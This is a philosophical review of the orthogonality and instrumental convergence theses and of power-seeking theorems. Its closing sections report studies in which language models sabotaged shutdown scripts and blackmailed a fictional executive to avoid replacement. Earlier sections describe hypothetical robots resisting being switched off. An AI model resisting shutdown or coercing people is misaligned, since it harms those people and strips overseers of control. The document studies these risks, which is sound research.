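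*How Weak Is the Orthogonality Thesis?* (2014) notes that Bostrom called these constraints "weak" in 2012 and dropped the word in *Superintelligence*. The blog post argues that the exceptions defeat the thesis, because indefinitely many goals are too complex for indefinitely many minds, and many others would undermine themselves. This objection would be serious if Bostrom had written "any", but he wrote "more or less any", which allows for exceptions. The exceptions also matter little to the argument about risk, which requires only that a superintelligence could have some goals that are bad for people. The goal of making paperclips, for example, is neither hard to understand nor self-undermining.

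The other authors separate intelligence from goals in much the same way in their definitions. Tegmark defines intelligence as the "ability to accomplish complex goals". For Russell, roughly, a thing is intelligent to the extent that its actions can be expected to get it what it wants, given what it perceives. Neither definition restricts the goals, and Ord largely follows Bostrom and Russell. If intelligence is just skill at reaching goals, a bad goal can't make an agent less intelligent, and no observation could show otherwise. Whether an agent can have both the skill and a bad goal remains an open question.

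### Four readings of one thesis

People have used the name "orthogonality thesis" for claims of very different strength.

| Reading | What it claims | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Logically possible | There is no contradiction in a superintelligent agent with almost any final goal. | A proof that high intelligence contradicts a large class of goals |
| Physically possible | Such agents could exist in this universe. | A physical or computational limit that rules them out for a large class of goals |
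| Buildable by us | If people can build a superintelligence at all, they can build one with almost any final goal. | A demonstration that every workable method leads to a narrow set of goals |
| Statistically independent | Among the AIs that people build, knowing how intelligent one is reveals nothing about its goals. | A reliable correlation between intelligence and goals |

In symbols, statistical independence means that

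P(goal given level of intelligence) = P(goal)

Suppose engineers build 50 weak AIs and 50 strong ones, and 25 of the weak ones and 5 of the strong ones have harmful goals. The chance of a harmful goal is 50 percent for a weak AI and 10 percent for a strong one, so intelligence and goals are not independent. But it is still possible for a strong AI to have harmful goals, since five of them do.

Suppose all hundred machines have the same benevolent goal. Their goals are then statistically independent of their intelligence, yet nobody is in danger. Someone who argues from independence to near-certain disaster is therefore also assuming that builders in effect pick a machine's goal at random from an enormous range, most of which is bad for people.

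A speaker can easily slip from claiming that an unfriendly superintelligence is possible, which is hard to deny, to assuming that its goals would bear no relation to what its builders wanted. The name "orthogonality thesis" adds to the confusion because many people take "orthogonal" to mean "uncorrelated". Two informal online polls of people interested in AI risk hint at this confusion. In one, 14 of 16 respondents took the thesis to imply that intelligence and final goals have no relationship, or only an extremely weak one. In the other, which used different wording, 10 of 13 chose answers about theoretical possibility. Both samples are tiny, and some respondents to the first poll may have understood "no relationship" to mean only that neither logically implies the other. An early comment on the second poll called independence clearly false, which may have discouraged people from choosing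 that answer. However people read the thesis, the claim that an unfriendly superintelligence is likely needs evidence beyond the fact that one is possible.

### Armstrong's narrower version and Yudkowsky's stronger one

In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Stuart Armstrong, then Bostrom's colleague at the Future of Humanity Institute, first concedes that the thesis is false if taken literally. He then defends a narrower version, that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any final goals, provided that the goals are of feasible complexity and don't refer to the agent's own intelligence. The first condition excludes a goal that would take five planets' worth of material to write down, and the second excludes "I want to be much less efficient!"

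Armstrong's argument for physical possibility uses AIXI, a mathematical description of an agent that would pursue any reward about as well as possible. AIXI is incomputable, so nobody could run it. But suppose something like AIXI had a goal G and tried to design an agent that would pursue G and could run on real hardware. If it succeeded, such an agent could exist, even though its designer can't. Anyone who denies the thesis has to say that, for some G, this designer would fail, as would a human society with a million years and huge resources, and that no course of evolution or training could produce the agent.

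Armstrong calls these extraordinarily strong claims. He also acknowledges that they all follow from the critic's first claim, that no efficient real-world agent with goal G can exist. The list therefore makes the denial more vivid but adds no independent arguments against it. Still, a critic ought to be able to say what would stop the designer from building such an agent, and for a goal like making paperclips it is hard to think of anything.

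Armstrong says that his results make the thesis more likely for agents that people could build, but don't prove it. He describes two ways it could fail. "Convergence" means that every superintelligence people design would end up with one of a small set of goals. "Incompleteness" means only that there would be large categories of goals that none of them could have. His best argument against both involves an Oracle, a superintelligent AI that only answers questions about the world. If people could build one, they could connect it to a human-level AI with goal G. That AI would ask the Oracle what each possible action would lead to, then choose the action that best served G. Together, the two would amount to a superintelligence with goal G. This argument works well against convergence but less well against incompleteness, which Armstrong agrees is the more plausible of the two.

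Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis* gives the stronger version of the thesis, which Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent theorist of AI risk, favors. The weak form claims only that some possible design is an agent that pursues paperclips. The strong form adds that such an agent needn't be twisted or inefficient, and that pursuing the goal involves no difficulty beyond that of the goal itself. Suppose aliens offered people a million dollars' worth of new wealth for every paperclip. People would have no special difficulty working out how to make a great many. According to the strong form, an agent that wanted paperclips for their own sake could be at least as good at it.

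Arbital also describes what would make the strong form false. Perhaps an agent could keep wanting paperclips only if a blind spot kept it from noticing how pointless they are, and perhaps that blind spot would also make it worse at planning. An agent that made paperclips only for payment would then outperform one that wanted them for their own sake. This is a claim about how minds work, and experiments could provide evidence for or against it.

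Heylighen's argument of this kind is the most direct attack on physical possibility. He argues that to pursue one goal single-mindedly, a machine would have to consider everything that might get in the way. For a paperclip factory, the obstacles include hurricanes, rust, termites, software bugs and nesting birds, and each remedy causes new problems. The number of possible plans grows so fast that no computer could examine them all, even one made from every particle in the universe. People avoid this problem because their many evolved values lead them to consider only what is relevant, but a machine with a single goal would lack such values.

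This is a sound objection to a machine that searches every possibility, but a superintelligence wouldn't need to do that. The people in the alien example couldn't examine every plan either, and they would still make a lot of paperclips by using what they know about factories and ignoring what seems unlikely to matter. A machine could learn the same shortcuts and use them to pursue its one goal. Heylighen would have to show that nobody can learn what is relevant without also coming to value other things for their own sake, and counting the possible plans doesn't show that.

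### Would a superintelligence have to be moral?

An older objection to the orthogonality thesis is that a sufficiently intelligent mind would discover what is right and then want to do it. Bostrom notes that this objection fails if David Hume was right that beliefs can't move anyone to act without some desire. But many philosophers reject Hume's theory, so Bostrom gives three ways in which the thesis could be true without it.

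An agent might have the beliefs that are supposed to motivate it, but have standing desires strong enough to override that motivation. Or a mind might become arbitrarily intelligent without acquiring those beliefs. Or someone might build a system so alien that nothing in it corresponded to what people call beliefs and desires, though it still pursued its goal with great skill.

Bostrom also considers the possibility that there are objective moral facts which motivate any fully rational agent who understands them. He answers that an agent could be superb at planning and yet lack whatever faculty it takes to understand them. He borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pains and pleasures in the ordinary way, except for those that will fall on a Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over the mildest pain next Wednesday. Parfit considers this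 irrational, but the man could still be excellent at working out how to get what he wants.

Each of these replies describes something that might be true. That is enough to defend a claim that something is possible, because the objector has to rule them all out. It would be a poor defense of the claim that a superintelligence will probably be immoral.

Philosophers have since tried to close the gaps. Häggström (2018), in *Challenges to the Omohundro–Bostrom framework for AI motivations*, considers four possible challenges to Bostrom's account, one of which is moral realism, the view that there are objective moral truths. Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, reconstructs the argument as follows. There are moral truths, and people can know them, so a superintelligence would know them. According to moral internalism, anyone who sincerely judges that they ought to do something is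 motivated to do it. A superintelligence would therefore have a motive to act morally. Many specialists in metaethics, the study of what morality is, hold these views. In a 2020 survey, about 65 percent of them accepted or leaned toward moral realism. About 41 percent accepted or leaned toward internalism, and 45 percent toward its opposite.

Dung's reply is that internalism is a claim about what counts as a moral judgment. A professor of ethics might give excellent moral advice and feel no inclination to follow it. Internalists allow that such a person could exist, but they say that when the professor says "I ought to keep my promise", it isn't a sincere moral judgment. Likewise, if a superintelligence said that killing is wrong and then turned everyone into paperclips, internalists would conclude that it hadn't really judged killing to be wrong, which Dung remarks is not comforting.

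A moral realist could still answer that a mind incapable of real moral judgment isn't superintelligent. People can use the word that way, but as Arbital points out, they gain nothing by refusing to call a machine "intelligent" if it can enclose a star and collect all its energy.

Dung also discusses the philosopher Peter Railton's suggestion that learning to respond to moral features of a situation and learning to respond to other features may depend on each other. Railton's evidence includes the cognitive deficits of psychopaths. If he is right, most systems that become highly intelligent will pick up moral abilities on the way. Dung answers that being able to reason about morality is different from wanting to act on it. This reply seems less secure than his point about internalism, because responding appropriately to moral features might well include caring about them. But as Dung says,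 Railton's suggestion is compatible with the thesis as Bostrom stated it. It conflicts only with the view that intelligence and goals are statistically independent.

### Does "intelligence" change its meaning?

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, accept the orthogonality thesis but deny that it helps to show any danger from AI. As they reconstruct it, the standard argument for danger has two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The second is the orthogonality thesis, that any level of intelligence can go with any goals. They think each premise is true when read charitably, but only because "intelligence" means something different in each.

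In the premise about losing control, "intelligence" means general intelligence, the kind humans have but more of it. In the premise about goals, it means instrumental intelligence, which is skill at finding ways to reach a goal that someone else has supplied. Müller and Cannon compare this to the difference between a general and a foot soldier. The soldier finds good ways to carry out an order, while the general has to keep asking what the problem is and may decide to lose a battle in order to win the war. An AI with only instrumental intelligence would stay inside its task, as a chess program only plays chess. An AI with general intelligence could escape human control, but it could also ask whether its goal was worth pursuing.

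Müller and Cannon illustrate the difficulty with a vastly improved Go program. People who worry about AI assume that the program could think "I cannot win at Go if I am turned off", and even that killing everyone would improve its chances. They apparently also assume that it could never think that some things matter more than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon find it arbitrary to allow the first two thoughts but rule out the third.

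Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that the argument requires only instrumental intelligence. A superintelligent program could consider whether winning at Go is worthwhile. But it needs a standard to decide between two goals, and its only standard is its present goal. A paperclip maximizer that wonders whether to preserve ecosystems instead will ask which choice leads to more paperclips, and will nearly always keep its current goal. Häggström also points out that missing some thoughts need not show a lack of intelligence, since a very intelligent mind will also fail to conclude that the moon is made of green cheese. If "better" means "more games won", then it is false that keeping a promise is better than breaking it when the number of wins is the same.

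Häggström has the stronger argument about what is possible. Müller and Cannon's main evidence is that people reflect on their goals and sometimes change them. This shows that an intelligent being can do so, but they need to show that every sufficiently intelligent being must, and that it would end up with harmless goals. They consider an AI that reflects on its goals and never revises them, but dismiss the idea because people sometimes revise theirs, while Häggström gives a reason why a machine might not.

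Häggström's reply has a weakness, though, when people use it to predict what real machines will do. A biologist asked him why a paperclip maximizer couldn't come to see that ecosystems are more valuable. He answered that if it switched for that reason, its goal had never been paperclips but something like "make paperclips until something worthier turns up". On this rule, no observation could show a machine abandoning its final goal because of a moral insight, since the change would prove that observers had misidentified the goal. This is harmless in a thought experiment, where the author may stipulate the goal, but it protects a prediction about real machines from refutation, much as the excuses of Marc Lange's four-minute miler protected her boast. Häggström also assumes that the machine has a clear final goal, though he doubts that people do.

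### Agents that rewrite their own goals

A machine might also change its final goal for purely selfish reasons. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) describes a paperclip maximizer that reaches human-level intelligence and realizes its programmers will probably turn it off. It could promise to look after them, but they would know it would break the promise once it no longer feared them. It therefore rewrites its goals to give equal weight to paperclips and to the programmers' wishes, and later makes its code easier to read so that people can check. The change serves its original goal because the machine can make more paperclips if it stays on.

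The three authors say a change like this is likely when the agent expects the change to serve its old goals better, cares how others treat it, and has goals that others can at least partly see. In their view, an agent far more powerful than everyone else keeps its goal because it has nobody to reassure. One that faces a few powerful rivals will probably change its goal somewhat. Where many equal rivals compete on the edge of survival, all of them may end up with nearly the same goals, the ones best suited to bargaining and making threats.

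Whether this is a counterexample depends on what Bostrom meant by "freely vary". Miller and colleagues distinguish two versions of the thesis. In the first, almost any intelligence and almost any goal are compatible in every environment. In the second, for almost any such pair, there is some environment where they are compatible. The rewritten paperclip maximizer counts against the first version but not the second. (The first, "strong" version is different from Yudkowsky's, which is about how efficient the agent can be.) Bostrom claims only that the combinations are possible in principle, so the example does not refute his thesis. Miller and colleagues also expect no change in the case that worries him most, a single machine that nobody can stop.

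### What the good behavior of today's models bears on

Heylighen has a simpler reason for rejecting the thesis for large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. They learn from human writing, so they absorb people's values along with their knowledge. If a user asks one to design a system that maximizes paperclip production, it will discuss machinery and materials, and Heylighen says there is zero probability that it will propose using human flesh. He concludes that orthogonality doesn't apply to these models.

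Zero is too confident an estimate for a system that chooses its words partly by chance, but suppose the observation is broadly right. It counts against statistical independence, because if more capable models also tend to behave better, a model's capability helps predict its behavior. It doesn't count against the other three readings. Developers train these models on human text and then train them to be helpful and decent, so good behavior is likely whether or not the same methods could produce a vicious model. The likelihood ratio is therefore close to 1, and good behavior in existing models is little evidence that a malevolent one is impossible.

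Even the evidence against statistical independence is mixed. *Architectural Wisdom* (2026) notes that language models have become much more capable in three years, but that sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and unsafe use of software tools have persisted across generations. Behavior is also only indirect evidence about final goals, because a machine may behave well as a means to some other goal.

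A different kind of experiment could provide evidence about what people can build. Dung says that undermining the thesis would require showing that an agent needs particular final goals to have, or to learn, certain problem-solving abilities. Researchers could test this by training capable models toward bad or pointless goals and checking whether their abilities suffer. So far the evidence favors the thesis. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error to collect as much of a specified reward as it can, and the method works for more or less any reward that isn't too rare. Some programs for playing video games have become very good at something pointless, circling endlessly to collect points instead of playing the game as their designers intended. Dung leaves open whether such a wide choice of rewards could also produce the ability to solve a broad range of complex problems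 in the real world. If only a narrow set of rewards could, that would be strong evidence against the claim that people can build a superintelligence with almost any goal, though such a machine might still be physically possible.

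## What does the instrumental convergence thesis predict?

According to the instrumental convergence thesis, some means help with so many final goals that an observer might predict part of a superintelligent machine's behavior without knowing its goal. This applies even if the machine could have almost any final goal, as the orthogonality thesis claims. Similarly, someone who doesn't know a driver's destination can still predict that the driver will want fuel.

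Bostrom says that several things would make an agent more likely to achieve its goal "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations". He infers that these things are "likely to be pursued by many intelligent agents." This cautious claim describes a tendency, so a few exceptions wouldn't refute it. Bostrom also says that the thesis might let an observer predict that a superintelligent machine will try to acquire resources, but not how, because the machine may think of methods that no person would.

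### Bostrom's five values

Bostrom lists five means that he expects to be useful for most goals, and he grants exceptions to each.

| Means | Why it would help | When it might not |
|---|---|---|
| Self-preservation | An agent that still exists can go on working toward its goal. | An exact copy could do the work instead. |
| Keeping its final goals | A future self will serve the present goal only if it still has that goal. | Others will make deals only with an agent whose goals they trust, or the agent has a goal about what its own goals should be. |
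| Cognitive enhancement | A better thinker makes better decisions. | Good advice is available, or extra intelligence costs more than it returns. |
| Better technology | The agent gets more of what it wants from the same inputs. | The technology costs too much to develop, or it could threaten the agent's own stability. |
| Resources | Matter, energy and computing power serve almost any goal. | The agent can't use them cheaply, or rivals already hold them. |

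Many of these exceptions are familiar from ordinary life. People who decide to have a child often expect to gain a new final goal, the child's welfare. Handloom weavers had good reason to oppose mechanized looms, which made cloth more efficiently but threatened to make their skill worthless. A sea squirt larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its own brain.

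The pursuit of resources matters most for the danger to people, because people are made of usable matter and depend on much more of it. Bostrom argues that even a machine with a modest goal could keep using more resources. His example is a machine that wants to make exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could keep checking the count. Each check would be worth less than the last, but if using resources had no downside for the machine and it had nothing better to do, it would never have a reason to stop. The argument depends heavily on that condition, because a machine that put even a small value on leaving people alone would stop as soon as another check was worth less than that.

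Bostrom thinks the reasons for acquiring resources are clearest for a single superintelligent machine that faces no serious opposition. He admits that nobody fully understands how those reasons apply when there are several powerful machines.

### The chess robot and the coffee robot

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro made a bolder version of the claim a few years earlier. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro 2007) says that certain drives will appear in sufficiently advanced AI systems "of any design", and defines drives as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted." Bostrom avoids the word "drive" because it suggests an urge. Most people fill out a tax return every year to stay out of trouble, for example, without having any urge to do it.

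Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a lecture he gave in March 2008, illustrates the claim with a robot that only wants to play chess. The robot will try to stop anyone from turning it off, because then it would play no more chess. It will also try to copy itself onto other machines and steal resources, since it has no reason to care whom it hurts. Omohundro argues that such a machine, if it can rewrite itself, would also remove inconsistencies from its preferences, because they can make it waste resources. For example, someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis could drive in circles forever, wasting fuel. Bostrom is less sure, because an agent that doesn't expect anyone to exploit an inconsistency may not find it worth fixing.

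The words "unless explicitly counteracted" make Omohundro's claim hard to test. If engineers train a chess robot to accept shutdown and it does, they have counteracted the drive, so the result doesn't count against the claim. A fairer test would use capable machines that have clear goals but no training to accept shutdown. If many of them let people turn them off even though this kept them from achieving their goals, that would be strong evidence against the claim. This test is hard to run on commercial language models, because their developers train nearly all of them to follow instructions.

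The best-known example is a robot that can't fetch the coffee if it's dead, which Russell uses to illustrate the off-switch problem in *Human Compatible*. *Fetch The Coffee!* quotes a debate with other AI researchers in which Russell describes a toy version. The robot's only reward comes from fetching the coffee, a human may switch it off, and the robot has a button that switches off the human. Russell says the robot will necessarily press the button, and he calls this "a simple mathematical observation".

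He is right about the toy problem. Suppose the coffee is worth 1 and there is a 1 percent chance that the human will switch the robot off. Pressing the button that switches off the human raises the robot's expected reward from 0.99 to 1. But if the robot also loses 0.02 for switching off a human, pressing the button yields only 0.98, so the robot won't press it. No experiment could refute this calculation, but it doesn't show how many real machines will have coffee as their only goal.

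### Three claims in one thesis

The philosopher David Thorstad argues that people who use the thesis to predict disaster conflate several claims. He distinguishes three of them in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026).

| Claim | Type | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Usefulness: certain means would help with a wide range of goals. | A tendency claim about what would help an agent that had it | Many goals and situations in which having these means makes no difference or does harm |
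| Pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents are likely to pursue those means. | A tendency claim about behavior | Capable agents with varied goals that regularly pass up the means when they could get them cheaply |
| Catastrophic pursuit: they are likely to pursue them so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its future. | A tendency claim about behavior, with a conditional inside it | Capable agents that regularly stop at modest amounts when they could take far more at people's expense |

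Bostrom's wording includes both the usefulness claim and the pursuit claim, and he infers the second from the first. The inference isn't safe. Thorstad would find more money useful for many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow adds that a billion dollars would help him achieve his ends, but he isn't likely to try to become a billionaire, because he values the time it would take more than the money.

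Gallow argues that what counts as a sacrifice depends on what an agent wants, so anyone who says a superintelligent machine could get resources with little sacrifice is already assuming something about what it wants. This is fair, but a machine that can do in a minute what takes a person a year will give up less of most things it might want, so greater ability probably does bring the usefulness and pursuit claims closer together.

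The step to catastrophic pursuit is larger. Most people pursue money, few would rob a bank for it, and hardly anyone tries to rule the world. People who defend this step usually argue that engineers will give machines the wrong goals by mistake. Thorstad replies that a goal can be slightly wrong without being dangerous. A machine that cares a little too much about people drinking green tea has a slightly wrong goal, but it won't destroy humanity to achieve it. To cause a catastrophe, the machine would have to care far too little about people losing control, or care so much about something else that getting more of it would outweigh that loss.

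Engineers do make such mistakes on a small scale. In one experiment, they rewarded a system for the height of the top of a red block after the system let go of it, hoping that it would learn to stack the block on a blue one. It learned to turn the red block on its end instead. In another, an agent trained to open chests with keys learned to collect keys, and ignored the chests when keys were plentiful. Thorstad says that no known case involves an error close to as large as a catastrophe would require, and that many of the cases involve very simple systems. That is a good reason not to treat the red block experiment as a small catastrophe, but it is weaker evidence about what more capable systems would do, because a system that can only move blocks has no opportunity to make a larger mistake.

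### A robot with an off switch and a room

Several researchers have tried to prove a version of the thesis mathematically. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) is the best-known attempt. It studies agents that move among a fixed number of states and get a reward in each one. A policy specifies the agent's action in every state, and an optimal policy collects as much reward as possible. The paper examines which actions are optimal for most reward functions, meaning most ways of assigning rewards to states.

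A smaller problem than theirs shows how the argument works. A robot stands in a hallway. It can press its off switch and stay off forever, or it can enter a room it can't leave and stay forever at the window or at the bookcase. Only the robot's long-run average reward counts, so the time it spends on the way doesn't matter. Suppose the three final states have rewards of 3, 2 and 1, in any of the six possible orders.

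| Reward for being off | Reward at the window | Reward at the bookcase | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1 | Switch off |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | Switch off |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | Enter the room |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | Enter the room |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | Enter the room |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | Enter the room |

Entering the room is best in four of the six orders. Swapping the rewards for being off and for standing at the window turns any reward function that makes switching off best into one that makes entering the room best. Each function that makes switching off best can therefore be paired with one that makes entering the room best, and the functions that make the bookcase best are left over as further cases for entering. If the room had 99 places to stay instead of two, switching off would be best in one of every hundred orders.

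Turner and colleagues prove this in a far more general form. Roughly, if one set of options contains a copy of another, with the states relabeled, then at least as many arrangements of the rewards favor the larger set. They define the power of a state as how well an agent starting there could do on average, over all the rewards it might have:

Power(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × average of [V(s) − R(s)]

R(s) is the reward for being in state s. The formula subtracts it because the agent is already there and can't change it. V(s) is the largest total reward the agent can collect from s onward, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much weight later rewards get. The fraction in front keeps the result on the same scale as a single reward. If each reward is a random number between 0 and 1, the power of being off is 1/2, the average of one such number, and the power of having just entered the room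 is 2/3, the average of the larger of two such numbers.

They apply the result to the video game Pac-Man, in which a player who meets a ghost dies and the game ends. If we changed only the score, replacing it with an arbitrary reward function, staying alive would still be best for most functions, because a living player can reach thousands of final states and a dead one can reach only one. They conclude that agents which maximize average reward "would generally stop us from deactivating them, if physically possible."

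The theorem is about optimal policies in small, fully visible worlds. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that most real tasks aren't fully visible and that even superhuman trained systems are rarely optimal. They only conjecture that such systems will accumulate resources at the expense of others, and they say they don't yet understand when seeking power would take it from others.

### Does the count predict anything?

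Thorstad first objects that the theorem is about resisting shutdown, which isn't the same as trying to take control of humanity. Power in the mathematical sense only means being in a good position to achieve one's goals, and an agent could want that in order to save the whales. This objection succeeds against the catastrophic pursuit claim. Shutdown resistance would still matter, because people would lose their simplest way of stopping a machine whose goals turned out to be wrong.

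He then supposes that the designers replace the off switch with a door to "Dreamland", a large set of harmless states that the agent can move among freely but never leave. In each one, the agent does something like count sheep. In the hallway problem, if Dreamland had 98 states and the room still had two, Dreamland would be best in 98 orders out of a hundred. By the same reasoning, most agents should walk into Dreamland and count sheep forever, and the danger would be easy to remove. A defender could answer that a clever agent would see that the sheep-counting states are all much alike and value them about equally. But then the number of states doesn't determine what the agent will do, and the original argument relied on that number.

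Thorstad also questions whether counting reward functions shows anything about how an agent will behave. Suppose a man can help an old woman across the street, rob her, blackmail her or murder her, and he values these at 1, −100, −150 and −500. There are 24 ways to rearrange the four values, and helping her has the highest value in only six of them. Nobody would conclude that he has a 75 percent chance of committing a crime, because his values came from his upbringing and weren't assigned at random. Similarly, engineers train a machine for a purpose, and if the training works even moderately well, some arrangements are much more likely than others.

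This is the most damaging of the three objections, and Turner and colleagues partly anticipate it. They write that one should expect an arbitrary reward function to favor seeking power "in the absence of prior information", but that designers do provide such information, because they usually try to specify a good reward. They also warn that it may be hard to find a reward function that gives no incentive to seek power in a harmful way. Their theorem supports the usefulness claim well, since it shows that keeping options open helps with most rewards. To defend the pursuit claim, one also needs evidence about the goals that training actually produces.

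### When is one option more powerful than another?

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, looks for a result that doesn't depend on the details of reinforcement learning. He imagines an agent moving through a tree of decisions and chance events to one of several outcomes. A utility function assigns each outcome a number, and the agent maximizes the expected value of that number. To represent ignorance about the agent's goals, Tarsney treats the utility function as random, under three conditions. No outcome is more likely than another to get a high number, no utility function is ruled out in advance, and the agent almost certainly isn't indifferent among all the outcomes.

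In Tarsney's simplest definition, one option gives an agent more power than another if it lets the agent do everything the other does and something more. Suppose an agent with random preferences can take a ring with keys to rooms A and B, or a ring with keys to A, B and C. One time in three, C is its favorite room, and it takes the larger ring. Otherwise it has no preference between the rings and picks one at random. Its chance of taking the larger ring is therefore 1/3 + 2/3 × 1/2, or two thirds. Tarsney proves that the chance is always above one half when one option contains the other in this way. He also defines a stronger kind of advantage, in which an option improves the agent's chances of getting what it wants, whatever that is, as extra money might. An agent with random preferences almost certainly takes that option, and will even accept a small enough risk of a bad outcome to get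 it.

Tarsney argues that these results give some support to parts of Bostrom's list. An agent that survives has at least as many options as one that is destroyed, because it can still choose to do nothing. Free information also leaves an agent with at least as many options, because the agent can ignore it. He is less confident about resources, because few resources help with everything.

Most real choices, though, close off some possibilities and open others. Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of options and still predict which one a random agent is more likely to choose. His proof works for three or more outcomes, and three are enough to show the idea. Suppose a machine can either veto one outcome, leaving an even chance of the other two, or raise one outcome to a 60 percent chance, leaving 20 percent for each of the others. An easily pleased machine values two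 of the outcomes at 1 and the third at 0, while a machine that is hard to please values one at 1 and the other two at 0. The table shows the best expected value each machine can get, with a last column for a much greater degree of control.

| Machine | Veto one outcome | Raise one outcome to 60 percent | Raise one outcome to 99 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easily pleased | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.995 |
| Hard to please | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.99 |

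The easily pleased machine would prefer the veto to the 60 percent, and the other machine wouldn't. Neither option is simply more powerful, so an observer can't predict the choice without knowing which kind of machine is choosing.

The last column shows why prediction improves near absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome for certain. With 99 percent control, both machines get nearly everything they want. The easily pleased machine would still do very slightly better with the veto, which fits Tarsney's warning that great power may not tempt an agent whose prospects are already excellent. But for most goals, near-absolute power is worth large sacrifices or risks. Tarsney concludes that instrumental convergence may predict a good deal about a machine with a real chance of such power, which is the situation Bostrom's argument is about, but rather little about a machine in a crowded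 world where nobody can hope for it.

Even absolute power in this sense needn't harm anyone. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who all like mushrooms and green peppers but would go along with any topping another friend suggested. Each has absolute power over the pizza, and nobody has taken that power from anyone else. Agents compete for power when they want different things and won't defer to each other. That seems likely between people and a machine with a strange goal, but it doesn't follow from the theorem.

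Gallow reaches a more sceptical conclusion by a similar method. He imagines a superintelligent agent, Sia, whose desires are random and can concern anything in a possible future, including how that future came about. He finds that in any single choice between two actions, Sia is equally likely to prefer either. Sia might want resources for some purpose, but it might equally dislike acquiring them.

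Gallow does find three biases. Under somewhat stronger assumptions, Sia leans toward actions that leave less to chance. The effect may be small. In one of his examples, Sia's probabilities of choosing each of three actions are 38, 33 and 29 percent. In decisions with several stages, Sia leans toward choices that allow more choices later on. It also tends to keep its desires, at least in many simple cases. Suppose that keeping its desires will let it choose between two prizes, while changing them will leave it with a particular one. Two of the three possible futures then require keeping its desires, so if it is equally likely to prefer any of the three, it will keep them two times in three.

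He finds no general bias toward survival, cognitive enhancement, technology or resources, and he calls Bostrom's thesis "mostly false". A bias toward having more choices can even work against survival. Suppose Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, which offers the same choice again if it survives. Most of Sia's possible plans begin with a round of roulette, so if its desires are random and it can commit itself to a plan, it will probably play.

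This example also shows the weakness of Gallow's method. A machine that wanted to make paperclips or cure cancer would take the safe option, because it would have to survive to achieve its goal. Sia plays only because it is as likely to care about the number of rounds as about anything else, and people will hardly ever build a machine with desires like that. A supporter of Bostrom can therefore limit the thesis to goals about the outside world that take time to achieve, which makes the case that a machine would try to survive much stronger. But this limit assumes something about the machine's goals, and Gallow's main point, with which Thorstad and Tarsney largely agree, is that nobody can derive a prediction of catastrophe without such assumptions.

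They agree less about goal preservation, which Gallow considers the most plausible item on Bostrom's list. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, the philosophers Southan, Ward and Semler deny that rationality requires it. They argue that an agent is irrational if it fails to take the necessary means to a goal it has, but an agent that has dropped a goal no longer has it, and so isn't failing to pursue it. They may be right about what counts as irrational. For prediction, how the agent chooses before its goal changes matters more, and Häggström's point that the paperclip maximizer judges a change of goal by its current goal still applies to that choice.

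### What the behavior of current models can show

Nobody knows whether language models have final goals in the sense these theories require. Language models learn from human writing, which includes many stories about machines that resist being shut down. When a model resists shutdown, it may be reasoning that it can't finish its task if it is off, or it may be imitating those stories. It may also have learned to get around obstacles because its developers rewarded it for finishing tasks.

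*Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2025), from the nonprofit Palisade Research, reports tests of whether models interfere with being shut down. Each model was given a series of easy math problems. Partway through, a message warned that the computer was about to shut down, and the model could finish the series only by interfering with the shutdown script. In more than 100,000 trials with thirteen models, several of the models sometimes interfered. The highest rate was 97 percent, in trials where the instructions explicitly told the model not to interfere. The wording of the instructions made a large difference. In an early version of the experiment, OpenAI's model o3 sabotaged the shutdown in 79 out of 100 runs without an instruction to allow it, and in 7 out of 100 with one.

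This result supports the pursuit claim, because the models resisted shutdown without anyone giving them survival as a goal. It doesn't bear directly on catastrophic pursuit, since the models could gain only a few more math problems. Imitation is a weaker explanation than it might seem, because a computer script and a list of sums don't much resemble a story about a frightened robot. A habit of finishing tasks explains the result about as well as reasoning about means does. The two are hard to tell apart, and a machine with such a habit would be a problem even if it didn't reason about means. Comparing models that have finished their work with models that haven't would help to rule out imitation, because a model that resists in order to finish its task should stop once the task is done, while one imitating a robot afraid of death should keep resisting.

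*Agentic Misalignment* (Lynch and colleagues, 2025, at Anthropic) reports a more dramatic experiment, in which models were in charge of a fictional company's email. In the main scenario, a model read that an executive planned to replace it that afternoon and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail the executive in 96 percent of runs, and GPT-4.1 in 80 percent. The experiment bears on the pursuit claim too, and it shows that some models would harm a person to avoid replacement, at least in a test. But imitation is at least as good an explanation here, because a secret, a threat and a deadline are what a thriller writer would put in a story that ends in blackmail. In a further test, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed far more often when it stated that the situation was real (55 percent) than when it stated that it was in an evaluation (6.5 percent). That counts against the idea that it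 was knowingly acting out a story, though a model can follow a story's pattern without recognizing it as one.

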